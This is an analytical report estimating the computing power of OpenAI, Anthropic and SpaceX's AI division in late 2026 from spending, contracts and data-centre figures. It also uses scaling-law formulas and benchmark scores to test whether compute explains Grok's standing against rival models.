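OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Both figures date from May or earlier and describe the full year or its end, so neither directly gives a September total.

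If OpenAI grew at a steady percentage rate from 1.9 GW to 5 or 6 GW, it had 3.9 to 4.5 GW by late September. If the capacity it added beyond 1.9 GW provided about 1,150 H100e per megawatt, as Nvidia's newest chips do at Colossus 2, OpenAI would have had 4.0 to 4.7 million H100e in total.

The spending plan implies a similar number. Spread over a year, $50 billion is $5.7 million an hour. Long-term contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that prices for chip time had risen by about 30% by May. A mix of old and new contracts might therefore average $1.50 to $2.00, which would pay for an average of 2.9 to 3.8 million H100e over the year. With spending tripling annually, the level in late September would be about a quarter higher, or 3.6 to 4.8 million.

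These two checks are only partly independent, since the power forecasters may have known about the spending plan. Neither proves that the chips were running on time. Two days before Musk's forecast, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both labs were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were lagging. A company with all the capacity it had planned for would have little reason to look for sites that small, so the lower half of the range is more likely than the upper half.

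OpenAI's largest site is in Abilene, Texas, where the cloud company Oracle runs the first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives an estimate for Abilene that rose on 28 October from 421 to 618 MW and from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e. By 6 November Epoch AI put the site at 824 MW, the full capacity it had projected there. The timing of these increases partly reflects when new evidence arrived, so Abilene could have had anywhere from 421 to 618 MW in late September, or a little more. Either way, the site held well under a quarter of OpenAI's computing power. The rest came from Microsoft, CoreWeave and others, and OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI has also agreed to use AMD and Trainium chips and is having Broadcom make a chip that OpenAI designed, but Epoch AI assumes that none of these reached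 significant scale in 2025.

OpenAI had contracted for far more computing power than it had running. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI compute contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI had no public filing of its own, and most of its contracts had no disclosed cancellation terms. In April it told investors it planned to have 30 GW by 2030. These figures reflect how much OpenAI intended to grow and can't be used to estimate how much computing power its researchers had that autumn.

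### What Anthropic had running

Anthropic filed for a share sale in October, so its accounts allow a more recent estimate. It spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this growth with OpenAI's, which is 3x per year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend nearly $40 billion a year, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

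Spending exaggerates Anthropic's position, though, because it was paying two very different prices. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute in its bill almost certainly came from SpaceX, at more than twice the usual long-term rate. The other $4.86 billion paid for chips on longer contracts, mostly from Amazon and Google. A simple division gives the size of that part of the fleet:

H100e on long-term contracts = spending per hour ÷ price per H100e-hour

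The quarter had 2,208 hours, so Anthropic spent $2.2 million an hour on these contracts. In the first quarter it reportedly spent around $3 billion, or just under $1.20 per H100e-hour for the fleet it had at New Year, and less if the fleet grew during the quarter. At $1.00 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, $2.2 million an hour would pay for 1.4 to 2.2 million H100e. The low end of that price range allows for Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, and the high end for the usual price of Nvidia chips.

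The chips Anthropic rented from SpaceX by the end of September added 0.65 to 0.87 million, bringing its total to 2.0 to 3.1 million. SpaceX was receiving about half of Anthropic's compute spending while supplying roughly a quarter to two-fifths of its computing power.

Site data gives the lower end some support. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Adding that growth and the SpaceX chips to the 1.19 million Anthropic had at New Year gives 2.0 to 2.3 million. This leaves out anything new from Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave or Anthropic's own projects, and there must have been some. But the New Year figure is uncertain by several hundred thousand, so a total slightly under 2 million can't be ruled out.

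Anthropic paid SpaceX's prices because it was short of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's capacity planning at a conference in December 2025. He said Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. But annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic then had to find hundreds of thousands of chips at short notice, which SpaceX had available.

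Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic blamed the cost of short-term compute for much of its $567 million operating loss. So the company that Musk called the leader in AI was also struggling to get enough chips. A shortage of computing power evidently doesn't stop a lab from having the best model, at least while its competitors face shortages too.

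### What Anthropic had only been promised

Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. This is more than twenty times its annualised compute spending, and most of it is for capacity that didn't exist when Musk made his forecast. Only $70.7 billion, or 8%, is due in the year to September 2027. About half is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

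Some of the contracted computing power may never arrive. In the previous version of the filing, Anthropic classed $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total as conditional or open to termination. For example, according to Cape Fear Advisors, the cloud company Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its building. AIStockWire uses a narrower definition and counts $671.5 billion of Anthropic contracts, of which it marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable. The non-cancelable terms bind Anthropic to pay, but they don't guarantee that the supplier will finish on time.

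Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's commitments came to about 15 GW, and a few days later published the split by supplier from an October draft of the prospectus. The draft put commitments to Google's cloud business at $111 billion, Amazon's at $110 billion, Nscale and Lambda at up to $86 billion together, and Microsoft at $31 billion. Google-designed chips bought through Broadcom came to more than $160 billion.

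The 15 GW is several times what Anthropic had running, as the table of its main arrangements shows.

| Arrangement | Size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW by early November | Running |
| Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | Roughly 0.7–0.9 GW by late September | Running, with more due by December |
| Further Amazon capacity | Up to 5 GW | About 1 GW due during 2026 |
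| Google and Broadcom chips | 5 GW | Arriving over several years |
| Leased Google chips, financed by outside investors | More than 1 GW | Deliveries begun, continuing into 2027 |
| Five sites leased through Fluidstack | 1.43 GW | A few parts running, most under construction |
| TeraWulf site in Kentucky | About 401 MW | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Microsoft | About 1 GW | Unclear |
| AMD chips | 2 GW | Subject to terms on price and financing |

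The two largest deals, with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom, appear in an Anthropic funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a TeraWulf filing for the Kentucky lease. The Microsoft and AMD sizes come from The Information's count of the contracts, which 龙 summarised in September in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*.

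Adding up the rows would overstate Anthropic's future capacity. The leased Google chips will run at the five Fluidstack sites, so the rows count the same gigawatt twice, once as chips and once as buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside investors are paying for both. A company set up for the deal borrowed $34.5 billion to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. It is drawing the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive and expects to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The five building projects borrowed another $15.2 billion.

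One of the five, a Louisiana site owned by the former bitcoin miner Hut 8, also shows why contract sizes are hard to compare. It will draw 330 MW from the grid and supply 245 MW to computing equipment, a ratio of 1.35. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1.3 as typical. If a supplier quotes facility power, Anthropic's chips get about a quarter less than the quoted figure. The site is due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, just after Musk's date for taking the lead.

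Much of this construction depends on borrowed money. In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, because lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. On 25 October, Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depended on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. He had a commercial interest in making this claim, since SpaceX competes with those cloud companies for customers. But interest rates on SpaceX's own chip debt suggest that lenders had become more nervous since August, so he may have been partly right.

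Delays in Anthropic's long-term capacity from other suppliers wouldn't necessarily help Grok, because they would give Anthropic reason to rent from SpaceX for longer.

### Was Anthropic on course for 5 GW?

Measured AI, a newsletter on data centre construction that Parekh quotes, projected in October that Anthropic would have 5 GW at the end of 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The 2026 figure agrees with the earlier forecasts of 5 to 6 GW, but it looks high given Anthropic's accounts.

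The long-term part of Anthropic's fleet, at 1.4 to 2.2 million H100e, needed roughly 1.6 to 2.5 GW of IT power in the third quarter. SpaceX was due to be supplying Anthropic with a little over 1 GW by December, for a total of 2.7 to 3.8 GW. To reach 5 GW, Anthropic would have had to add at least another gigawatt of long-term capacity in three months. Its filing lists only $5.2 billion of commitments for longer-term compute in the fourth quarter, slightly more than the $4.86 billion it spent in the third.

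Those commitments are minimums, and that table omits some new leases, so Anthropic may have added more than this comparison implies. The two figures may also measure different things. If Measured AI's 5 GW is facility power, dividing by 1.3 gives 3.8 GW of IT power, which is at the top of the range. For Anthropic's computing equipment, 3 to 4 GW at year-end seems the better estimate.

The same doubt applies to the forecast for OpenAI, but OpenAI's accounts aren't public. If it fell 20% short of the 5 GW forecast, it would have 4 GW at the end of the year and about 3.3 GW in late September, equal to roughly 3.4 million H100e. That is slightly below the range estimated from its spending, but still five to seven times what SpaceX had for its own models.

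### The largest single sites

SpaceX compares best on the power of individual data centres. On 6 November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, with 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it first. Meta's Prometheus site was fourth, with 676 MW.

Even before that update, the data centres ranked differently by computing power than by electrical power. New Carlisle uses Amazon's chips, and if they are all Trainium2, its 1,037 MW supports about 0.8 million H100e. Colossus 2 had 1.11 million by Epoch AI's estimate, on slightly less power. Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, had about 1.0 million if its final 206 MW was as efficient as the rest. On the day New Carlisle ranked first by electrical power, a separate article listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*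 described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

The record for the largest site by computing power has changed hands several times. Since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. New Carlisle overtook Colossus 1 in June 2025, and Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus have also held the record at different times, according to Epoch AI. Meta did not have the leading model when it held the record, so owning the largest site is not enough to produce one.

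In late September, SpaceX kept only part of Colossus 2 for its own teams, equal to 0.5 to 0.7 million H100e. Abilene probably had 0.5 to 0.8 million at that time, and New Carlisle probably had 0.7 to 0.8 million, up from about 0.67 million in the middle of the year.

SpaceX had roughly as much computing power as either rival for one very large training run at a single site, which is the best argument that computing power alone didn't rule out Musk's first forecast. But SpaceX also had to fit its experiments, the Cursor team's work and all of Grok's users onto those same chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic had millions of H100e at other sites for such work.

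### The three companies compared

The table compares each company's largest site, the compute it controls and the compute it uses for its own models. Controlled compute includes chips in operation that a company owns or rents. Chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic count only toward Anthropic's total, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. Chips that SpaceX rents to Google and Reflection AI count toward SpaceX's controlled total but are excluded from the last row. "Disclosed" means the figure comes from the company itself, "estimated" means it is an outside measurement, and "inferred" means it was calculated from prices, contracts or forecasts.

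| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site by IT power, early November | 824 MW, Abilene (estimated) | 1,037 MW, New Carlisle (estimated) | 946 MW, Colossus 2 (estimated) | Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI |
| Largest site by H100e, early November | About 1.0 million (inferred) | About 0.8 million (inferred) | 1.1 million (estimated); 1.4 million from Musk's September chip list (disclosed) | SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic |
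| Compute controlled, late September | 3.6–4.8 million H100e (inferred) | 2.0–3.1 million H100e (inferred) | 0.8–1.0 million H100e (inferred) | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX |
| Compute used for own models, late September | 3.6–4.8 million H100e (inferred) | 2.0–3.1 million H100e (inferred) | 0.5–0.7 million H100e (inferred) | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX |

SpaceX owns 1.67 million H100e, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which own almost none of the chips they use. It can therefore describe itself as an infrastructure leader even though its AI division has less computing power available than either competitor.

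SpaceX's rental of computing power to Anthropic, which Musk called the leader, accounts for most of Anthropic's lead over SpaceX in computing power. Without the rental, the two would have had similar amounts, with 1.4 to 2.2 million H100e for Anthropic and up to 1.67 million available to SpaceX. The rental explains much less of the gap between SpaceX and OpenAI. Even if SpaceX had kept every chip at both Memphis sites, it would have had a third to a half of OpenAI's computing power.

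Cloud companies also run the two labs' models for their own customers, and the chips they use for this affect the comparison but not the ranking. Anthropic's figure includes these chips, perhaps a tenth of its total, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's figure excludes the ones Microsoft uses, which could raise it by as much as about 25%. Anthropic can't necessarily move its cloud partners' chips to research, so its usable total may be somewhat lower.

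SpaceX's row is also uncertain because it relies on Musk's list of 780,000 chips. If the last 110,000 weren't yet running, both its totals fall by about 0.28 million H100e. Epoch AI's documentation puts the amount available to SpaceXAI in mid-2026 at about 1.1 million H100e, higher than the 0.8 million in early July that the contracts imply. The difference is mainly because Epoch AI subtracted only Colossus 1 and not the chips Anthropic rented at Colossus 2.

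SpaceXAI fell further behind OpenAI in the first nine months of 2026, although the exact ratios are less clear than the trend. It had 0.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about the same amount nine months later, even though SpaceX's whole fleet had tripled. Over the same period, OpenAI's computing power more than doubled, and Anthropic's probably did too. SpaceXAI's computing power fell from about a third of OpenAI's to about a seventh.

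### What the end of the year could change

Musk promised to double Colossus 2 in early January, which would narrow the gap if SpaceX kept the new chips. On his schedule, SpaceX would have 1.7 to 1.9 million H100e for its own models, about as much as OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI would have 5.3 to 6.5 million by then if it reached the forecast 5 to 6 GW. SpaceX would still have at most a little over a third of OpenAI's computing power, but it would have gained on OpenAI for the first time since 2024.

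Epoch AI's September forecast is much worse for Grok. Colossus 2 would reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, bringing SpaceX's total to 2.1 million. Anthropic's agreements would take 1.1 to 1.3 million of that, and Google and Reflection AI another 0.3 million. SpaceX would be left with 0.5 to 0.7 million, the same as in September 2026. Which of the two outcomes happens depends mostly on how soon the new power supply in Memphis reaches its full size.

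SpaceX could come much closer by the end of 2027, when Musk expects it to have 13 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Measured AI forecasts 9.5 GW for Anthropic. By these figures, SpaceX would have at least as much as either company. If it gives half of the capacity it adds in 2027 to Grok and Cursor, as SemiAnalysis assumes, those two would have around 6.5 GW, or two-thirds of Anthropic's projected total. All three companies' figures are plans or forecasts, and SpaceX's requires the largest increase over what it has built so far. The end of 2027 is also nine months after the date Musk gave for taking the lead. To meet that date, SpaceX would have to build the best model with a fraction of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using.

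## Whether computing power explains the gap between the models

OpenAI had about seven times as much computing power as SpaceX in September 2026. If computing power were all that mattered, Grok would be about nine months behind. In August, it was only one or two months behind in independent tests. SpaceX's shortage of computing power is a real handicap, but it is a poor predictor of the company's results.

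### How error falls as training compute rises

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text, and its error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

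N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits extra compute optimally between a larger model and more text, the removable error is proportional to compute to the power −0.154 (0.154 is (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28)).

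Returns therefore diminish quickly. Doubling compute cuts the removable error by 10%, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You, 2024) corrects a mistake in the original fit, which lowers the 90 to about 50. A lab with seven times its rival's compute would have 25 to 30% less removable error. The formula covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and it doesn't convert error into scores on useful work.

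Better methods also reduce the compute a model needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year over a similar period, so compute contributed about three-fifths of the progress and methods about two-fifths.

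Later work makes that division less clear. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the whole period. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. Every leading lab already uses transformers, so this gain doesn't give OpenAI an advantage over SpaceX. But if the advantage of newer methods also grows with compute, a lab with few chips gains less from them and may miss their value in small tests.

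These growth rates give a rough way to convert a compute gap into time:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from methods)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the September compute ratio of seven implies a lag of about nine months, and the December 2025 ratio of 2.8 implies five. The calculation assumes that the labs have equally good methods and spend the same share of their chips on making models. Peter Wildeford's March estimate of seven months falls between the two.

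### What is known about the training runs

Published estimates of training compute are mostly for older models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, each took around 3 or 4 × 10^25 operations to train, so the three labs were then training at about the same scale. It estimates about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is more than ten times as much. There are almost no estimates for newer Claude models. An Epoch AI table of models, for example, leaves training compute blank for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

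Grok 4's short lead suggests that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. xAI used a very large run to train Grok 4, which took first place on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' main index when it came out. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it about four weeks later. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that it could gain more by extending reinforcement learning than by training a bigger model.

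The computing power SpaceX kept for itself in September, about 0.6 million H100e, could in principle repeat Grok 4's training in 16 days if the chips reached 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, or in 33 days with 16-bit arithmetic. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. If it used 50,000 chips for two months, the run took about 4 × 10^26 operations, close to Grok 4's total. The chip count and duration are guesses, but SpaceX had kept more than 300,000 chips for itself at the time, so the final run probably used far fewer than it had available.

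Compute could determine how well SpaceX trains Grok 5, even though the company had enough for Grok 4.5. Musk has mentioned a size of about 6 trillion parameters and a release before the end of 2026, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a blog post from a company that resells access to AI models. That is four times the size of Grok 4.5. If each fragment of text passes through the same fraction of the parameters, Grok 5 needs four times the compute for the same amount of text, or sixteen times if the text grows in proportion. Assuming Grok 4.5 took 50,000 chips two months to train, the smaller job would take six to ten weeks on all the chips SpaceX kept in September, and the larger one would take six to nine months.

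### Labs with more chips and weaker models

Comparing labs tests the claim more directly. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute at the end of 2025 and the lab's best score in mid-July 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index averages results from tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and Artificial Analysis cautions that it may not apply directly to every use.

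| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 | Best model, mid-July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini | Below 54 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.5 | 54 |
| Moonshot AI | Probably less than any of the above | Kimi K3 | 57 |

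Most of the scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Fable 5's score follows from that article's statement that the top three models were within three points of each other. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 beat all of Google's Gemini models.

For the five American labs, the rank correlation between compute and score is only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean that the labs rank in the same order on both. Five labs are too few for a reliable statistic, and the compute figures and scores are from dates seven months apart. Still, two labs with far more compute than SpaceXAI had weaker models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had less compute than SpaceXAI and a stronger model.

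Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is weaker evidence than it seems that compute doesn't explain the gap between the models. OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute, which is a lead of less than two months by the formula for lag. A small advantage in methods could outweigh that. OpenAI was also using about half its compute to serve users. If Anthropic used less than about 27% of its own that way, it had at least as much left for research as OpenAI did, but Anthropic hasn't published its share. The Washington Examiner reported that Musk called Anthropic the leader in July, but Anthropic's modest disadvantage in compute was much smaller than SpaceX's.

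By late September the labs with the most chips had moved up the rankings. Artificial Analysis's list of articles includes one from 30 September announcing that Gemini 4 Argon had returned Google to the top three labs. The other two were almost certainly Anthropic, whose models had just taken first and second place, and OpenAI. These three labs also had the most compute at the end of 2025. Compute may therefore matter more over a year than in any one month, because a lab with plenty of it has the resources to fix its mistakes after falling behind.

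Kimi K3's score also suggests that matching the leaders takes less compute than passing them. A follower can save compute by using published methods and by training on text written by stronger models, but that text helps less once the follower has caught up. SpaceX's compute shortage is therefore less of an obstacle to the Fable-class model Musk forecasts than to the lead he forecasts.

### Other explanations for Grok's position

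Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, which probably slowed its research. But Grok improved fastest after they left. Grok 4.3 scored 38 on the index, and Grok 4.5 reached 54 in July. The departures may help explain why xAI was so far behind in the spring, but they explain less of the gap that remained in the autumn.

The late start that Musk blamed can't alone explain why SpaceX stayed behind. Moonshot also started in 2023, and its model was ahead of Grok 4.5 within eight days of Grok's release.

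Better data is a better-supported explanation. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that Musk described the model as a new base of 1.5 trillion parameters, with data from Cursor added later in training. Cursor's product makes it well placed to see how programmers work with AI and which suggestions they accept, and few labs have such records. Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* gave Cursor some of the credit for SpaceX's progress. Grok 4.5 did especially well at coding and at agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps), the areas Cursor's data should improve.

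The new base model was also three times the size of the old one, so data and compute changed together. The effect of size seems to show in a test of factual knowledge, where Grok 4.5 answered 52% of questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. When it couldn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 54% of the time, up from 25%. Artificial Analysis describes this pattern as common in larger models, which recall more facts and are more confident.

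The effect of training methods is easier to isolate in Grok 4.6, because it came five weeks after Grok 4.5 and SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have changed the base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer run of supplemental training, higher-quality engineering data and an improved optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. SpaceXAI also had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples used in the next stage, then filtered out the bad ones. The new model gained five points on the index. The longer run and the rewriting both used chips, so only part of that gain came from changes that needed no extra computing power.

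The strongest argument that computing power explains the gap is that it limits experiments. Researchers find better methods and data by running experiments, and a lab with more chips can run more of them. In September, OpenAI would have had about 2.1 million H100e for research if it still used half its compute that way, while SpaceX had at most 0.6 million. If each set aside 0.2 million for a final training run, OpenAI would have 1.9 million left for experiments, almost five times the 0.4 million SpaceX would have even if it used no chips to serve users. A final run of the same size takes up a larger share of a smaller lab's chips, so the gap in compute for experiments is proportionally wider than the gap in total research compute.

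AI agents may strengthen this effect because they use chips to do research work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A lab short of chips must choose between running such agents and running the experiments they propose.

But Meta and Google DeepMind could both run more experiments than SpaceXAI in early 2026, and their models were still weaker in July. Much of the difference must come from which experiments the companies chose, how good their data was and what they trained their models for.

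### How fast SpaceX would have to grow

If SpaceX's compute grows by a factor of g each year and a rival's by r, and the rival starts with k times as much, the two are equal after this many years:

time to parity = ln k ÷ (ln g − ln r)

To draw level with a rival in t years, SpaceX must multiply its compute by g = r × k^(1/t) each year, where r is the rival's annual growth factor and k is the ratio of the rival's compute to SpaceX's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.83 times SpaceXAI's compute, and OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. To catch up in six months, SpaceXAI would have needed to grow by a factor of 4 × 2.83², or about 32, a year. The September estimates make catching up much harder.

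| Rival | Rival's compute ÷ SpaceX's | Rival's yearly growth | Yearly growth SpaceX needs | Increase needed in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 2.8 | 4-fold | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 7 (5.1–9.6) | 4-fold | 200-fold (110–370) | 14-fold (10–19) |
| OpenAI, September 2026, slower growth | 7 | 3.2-fold | 160-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 4.3 (2.9–6.2) | 4-fold | 70-fold (30–150) | 8.5-fold (6–12) |

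The slower rate for OpenAI comes from its estimated totals for December and September. Using it changes the result little, because the starting ratio matters far more than OpenAI's growth over so short a period.

SpaceX would need about 8.4 million H100e for its own models to match OpenAI in late March 2027. That is two and a half times the total it planned to own at the end of December, including the chips its customers use. The share it used for its own models had hardly grown in the nine months before Musk's forecast.

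Musk's schedule for the autumn would have raised that share from 0.6 to about 1.8 million H100e by early January, which is a growth rate of more than 50-fold a year. If SpaceX sustained that rate and OpenAI grew fourfold a year, SpaceX would match OpenAI's computing power after nine months, in June 2027. By then SpaceX would need about 12 million H100e for its own models, or over 10 GW of IT power. Its target for all the computing power it owns was 13 GW by December 2027.

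SpaceX's rivals look unlikely to help it by slowing down. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s of those chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second. By that estimate, Google and its customers, including Anthropic, received more computing power in three months than SpaceX had installed since 2024.

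The formula leaves out how the labs use their chips. On research compute alone, OpenAI's lead might be closer to fourfold than sevenfold, which would cut the growth SpaceX needs to about 60-fold a year, still more than it has ever achieved. The formula also leaves out any advantage SpaceX might have in methods. If SpaceX could train models with half the compute OpenAI needs, the ratio would fall from 7 to 3.5. To cancel the ratio entirely, its methods would have to be seven times as efficient as OpenAI's, an advantage equal to almost two years of the industry's past progress in methods.

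The forecast also omits the fact that a lab needs its chips well before it releases a model, which makes the forecast harder to meet. Musk said in late May that the base model behind Grok 4.5 had finished training, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 about six weeks later, on 8 July. If the next model takes as long, SpaceX would have to finish training its base model by mid-February to release it in late March. Chips that start work in early January could then contribute about five weeks of base training, or would have to be used immediately for reinforcement learning on an existing base model.

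### Grok's results so far

Grok came closest to the lead in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. GPT-5.6 Sol was then about a month old and Fable 5 two months old. Axios wrote that Musk had returned to AI's "elite ranks".

Grok 4.6 also reached that score cheaply, at an average of $0.84 per task on the index. On a test of long office projects, it read about a quarter as much text as Opus 5 at its maximum setting and took half as many steps. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the compute used while answering. SpaceXAI could probably have gained a point or two by letting Grok work longer, at a higher cost per task.

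The gap widened again within a month. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put both models six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok 4.6 had only just matched. Grok 4.6 still did well on some tests. It scored 66.7%, second to Astra's 68.5%, on a test that Artificial Analysis added to its index that month, in which models complete 657 business workflows across simulated applications.

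In August Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". SpaceXAI released it on 21 September, more than five weeks after the prediction. It has a larger base model and had a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares it with two rivals on seven tests.

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
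|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (CursorBench 4.0) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Coding (DeepSWE v1.1) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Multi-hour office work (AA Briefcase v1.1, rating) | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Multi-hour terminal work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Legal work (Harvey) | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
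| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 on three of the seven tests. It lost on two to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when Musk made his prediction. SpaceXAI chose the tests, and one of them, CursorBench, comes from its partner. The comparison also favors Grok 4.7 because it uses GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI included Astra in separate charts, one of which shows Grok 4.7 beating it by 1,695 to 1,542 on GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

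Grok's largest deficit is in long command-line tasks. In August, Grok 4.6 matched the leaders on an easier version of Terminal-Bench, with 88.4%. On version 3.0 it scored 26% against Fable 5's 34%, and on version 4.0 Grok 4.7 trailed Fable 5.1 by 20 points. An easy test can hide a real gap when several models score near the top, so Grok was probably further behind in August than its place on the index suggested.

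Musk's forecast on 24 September, three days after the release, implies that he didn't consider Grok 4.7 in the same class as Fable or GPT-6 either. Grok 4.7 also had newer models to catch up with. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first the day after Grok 4.7 came out, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second on 28 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol in the same period and replaced it a week later.

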